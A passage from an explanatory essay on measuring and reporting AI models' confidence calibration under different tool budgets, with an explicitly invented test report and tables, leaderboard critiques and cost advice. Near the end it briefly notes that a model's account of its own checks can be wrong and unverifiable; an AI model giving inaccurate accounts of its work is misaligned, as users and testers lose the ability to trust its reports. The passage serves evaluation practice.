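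Artificial Analysis shows that much fuller disclosure is practical. For one of its agent tests, it lists the exact version of every software package, the search engine, the five results per query, the 10-minute limit on each command and the 250-turn cap. It also notes that the model gets a warning as it nears the cap. But that test doesn't measure calibration. In HLE-Diamond, every model has to state a confidence, but the only score the company lists is accuracy. It could probably add a calibration score with little extra work.

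Printing the full prompts lets readers find problems that the authors don't discuss. In their test of browsing on the Chinese web, Zhou and colleagues told models without search to answer from their own knowledge instead of refusing, but didn't include this instruction in their prompt for search products. The comparison therefore changed the wording along with the access to search, which readers can see only because the paper prints both prompts. However, the paper's results table describes each system's browsing budget with just "Y" or "N".

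Scores with tools are even harder to interpret. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects results from developers' announcements, so budgets can differ between entries. It lists neither budgets nor calibration errors. Because copies of the test are online, the leaderboard marks systems whose developers mention filtering search results, but Zoom AI warns that a mark doesn't guarantee good filtering.

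### A sample statement

The following statement describes an invented test of an invented model.

> The testers ran Model A (version of 2 November 2026) at medium effort from 9 to 13 November 2026. Version 3 of the test has 1,020 questions, half factual and half mathematical, which were chosen without looking at any model's answers. The model attempted each question once under each budget, in a fresh session. Software enforced a cap of 32,000 generated tokens per run, counting reasoning, tool calls and the answer but not tool results. The prompt included this cap. When a run reached it, the model got another 300 tokens to write an answer and a confidence. With code, the model could run up to 10 Python 3.13 programs per question, offline, with NumPy and SymPy and a limit of 60 seconds each. With search, it could also make 10 queries to Engine B on the live web, with five results each, and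 read 10 pages. A filter blocked sites known to host the questions. The testers prompted the model to give a best guess every time, followed in the same response by "Confidence that this answer is right (0–100%)". The model still declined 20 questions under at least one budget, and the testers excluded these from all three columns. Any other treatment would change each accuracy by less than 2 points.

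| | Closed-book | With code | With code and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median tokens | 2,100 | 2,600 | 5,400 |
| Runs that hit the cap | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Programs per question, right / wrong | – | 1.1 / 1.7 | 0.9 / 1.6 |
| Searches per question, right / wrong | – | – | 3.2 / 6.5 |
| Answers at 95% (right) | 400 (280) | 600 (510) | 850 (765) |
| Answers at 65% (right) | 350 (140) | 250 (110) | 100 (50) |
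| Answers at 35% (right) | 250 (50) | 150 (30) | 50 (15) |
| Accuracy, with 95% interval | 47.0% ± 3.1 | 65.0% ± 3.0 | 83.0% ± 2.3 |
| Overconfidence gap, in points | +22.5 ± 2.8 | +13.5 ± 2.5 | +6.0 ± 2.1 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.225 | 0.135 | 0.060 |
| Brier score | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Cost | $20 | $40 | $250 |

The table gives the counts at each confidence level, so readers can recalculate the scores with another formula. For example, the RMS error is 0.23 closed-book and 0.07 with code and search.

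The results support the claim that, under the largest budget, Model A was right on 90% of the answers to which it gave 95% confidence. They also show that each added tool made the model more accurate and less overconfident on these questions. With search added, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well (AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71).

The test can't show what search does without code, because no run had that combination. It also can't show whether an answer given with 95% confidence is reliable when the search finds nothing useful, unless the testers score those runs separately. The results don't show which kind of question benefited from which tool, since the table pools facts and mathematics. They may not hold at high effort or after an update to Model A or Engine B. Readers also can't use them to rank Model A against a model that another team tested with a different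 prompt or different limits.

### Matching one budget to a claim

A tester who can test at only one budget should first write down the claim the result has to support, because that claim usually determines which budget to use.

| Claim | Suitable budget |
|---|---|
| The model knows which facts it has learned | Closed-book, with a best guess required |
| The model can tell when its own calculations are wrong | Reasoning without code, with a cap that nearly every run stays under |
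| Users can trust the assistant when it says 90% | The product's default settings and live tools |
| A new training method improved calibration | One budget, the same before and after, that leaves enough right and wrong answers |
| Search improves calibration | No single budget can show this |

A closed-book score would be a poor basis for the third claim. Of the answers Model A gave with 95% confidence, 70% were right closed-book and 90% were right with code and search, so the closed-book figure would make a product with both tools look much less reliable than it is. The reverse mistake is more dangerous, because a company that tests with both tools and then sells a version without them would lead users to expect 90% accuracy on these answers when the actual figure is 70%.

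Closed-book testing is probably the best default for a general leaderboard, which has no single claim for the budget to match. It costs little to run and is easy to repeat, but it doesn't measure the calibration of the answers people get from an assistant that searches. The budget should therefore appear next to the score, for example as "calibration error, no tools, high effort", and not only in a methods section.

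### The cost of several budgets

Testing three budgets needn't cost three times as much as testing one. In the invented test, the closed-book and code runs together cost $60, while the run with search cost $250. A team that can afford the most expensive run can nearly always afford a cheaper one too. A team with only $100 could run every question closed-book and about 300 of them with both tools, then compare the two budgets on those 300.

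Lee and colleagues ran a similar check on accuracy, rerunning two models on a sample of 100 questions with the search limit raised from 10 calls to 20. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy fell by 1 point and K-EXAONE's rose by 4. Changes that small could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size, so the check mainly rules out a large effect. It is still useful because a reader might otherwise blame the low scores on the 10-call limit.

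Measuring confidence by repeated sampling takes far more compute than testing under one more budget. Han and colleagues at Scale estimated that repeated sampling would take 100 times the compute on hard reasoning questions. Most testers will make better use of their money by recording stated confidence under three budgets than by measuring agreement among 100 samples under one.

### Listing the checks in the answer

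Few assistant users will read a calibration report, so the answer itself should include some of the same information in a short note, such as "from memory" or "from the agency's own page". Artificial Analysis already asks for something similar in its agent tests, prompting the model to record its assumptions in a final summary.

A model's account of its own work can be wrong, so the software that runs the tools should report whatever it can from its log, for example "three searches, two pages read, one program run". The model then needs to add only what the log lacks, such as which page supports the answer or which part of the problem the program solved. Testers can compare a sample of these statements with the logs, but neither users nor outside testers can check a model's claim that it redid a calculation in hidden reasoning.

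Asking for a list of checks also changes the confidence prompt, which may change the reported confidence, as it did for o3 when Han and colleagues asked for an explanation. A developer who adds this request should therefore measure calibration again with the new prompt.

The list of checks could also make readers too trusting, since a search that finds a related but wrong figure still counts as a search. Testers can measure this risk by comparing the accuracy of answers that have the same stated confidence but different checks. Suppose answers at 90% confidence are right 92% of the time when the model cites a supporting page and 60% of the time when it answers from memory. The list would then give users a good reason to look up the answers from memory, but the model should also have stated lower confidence in them.
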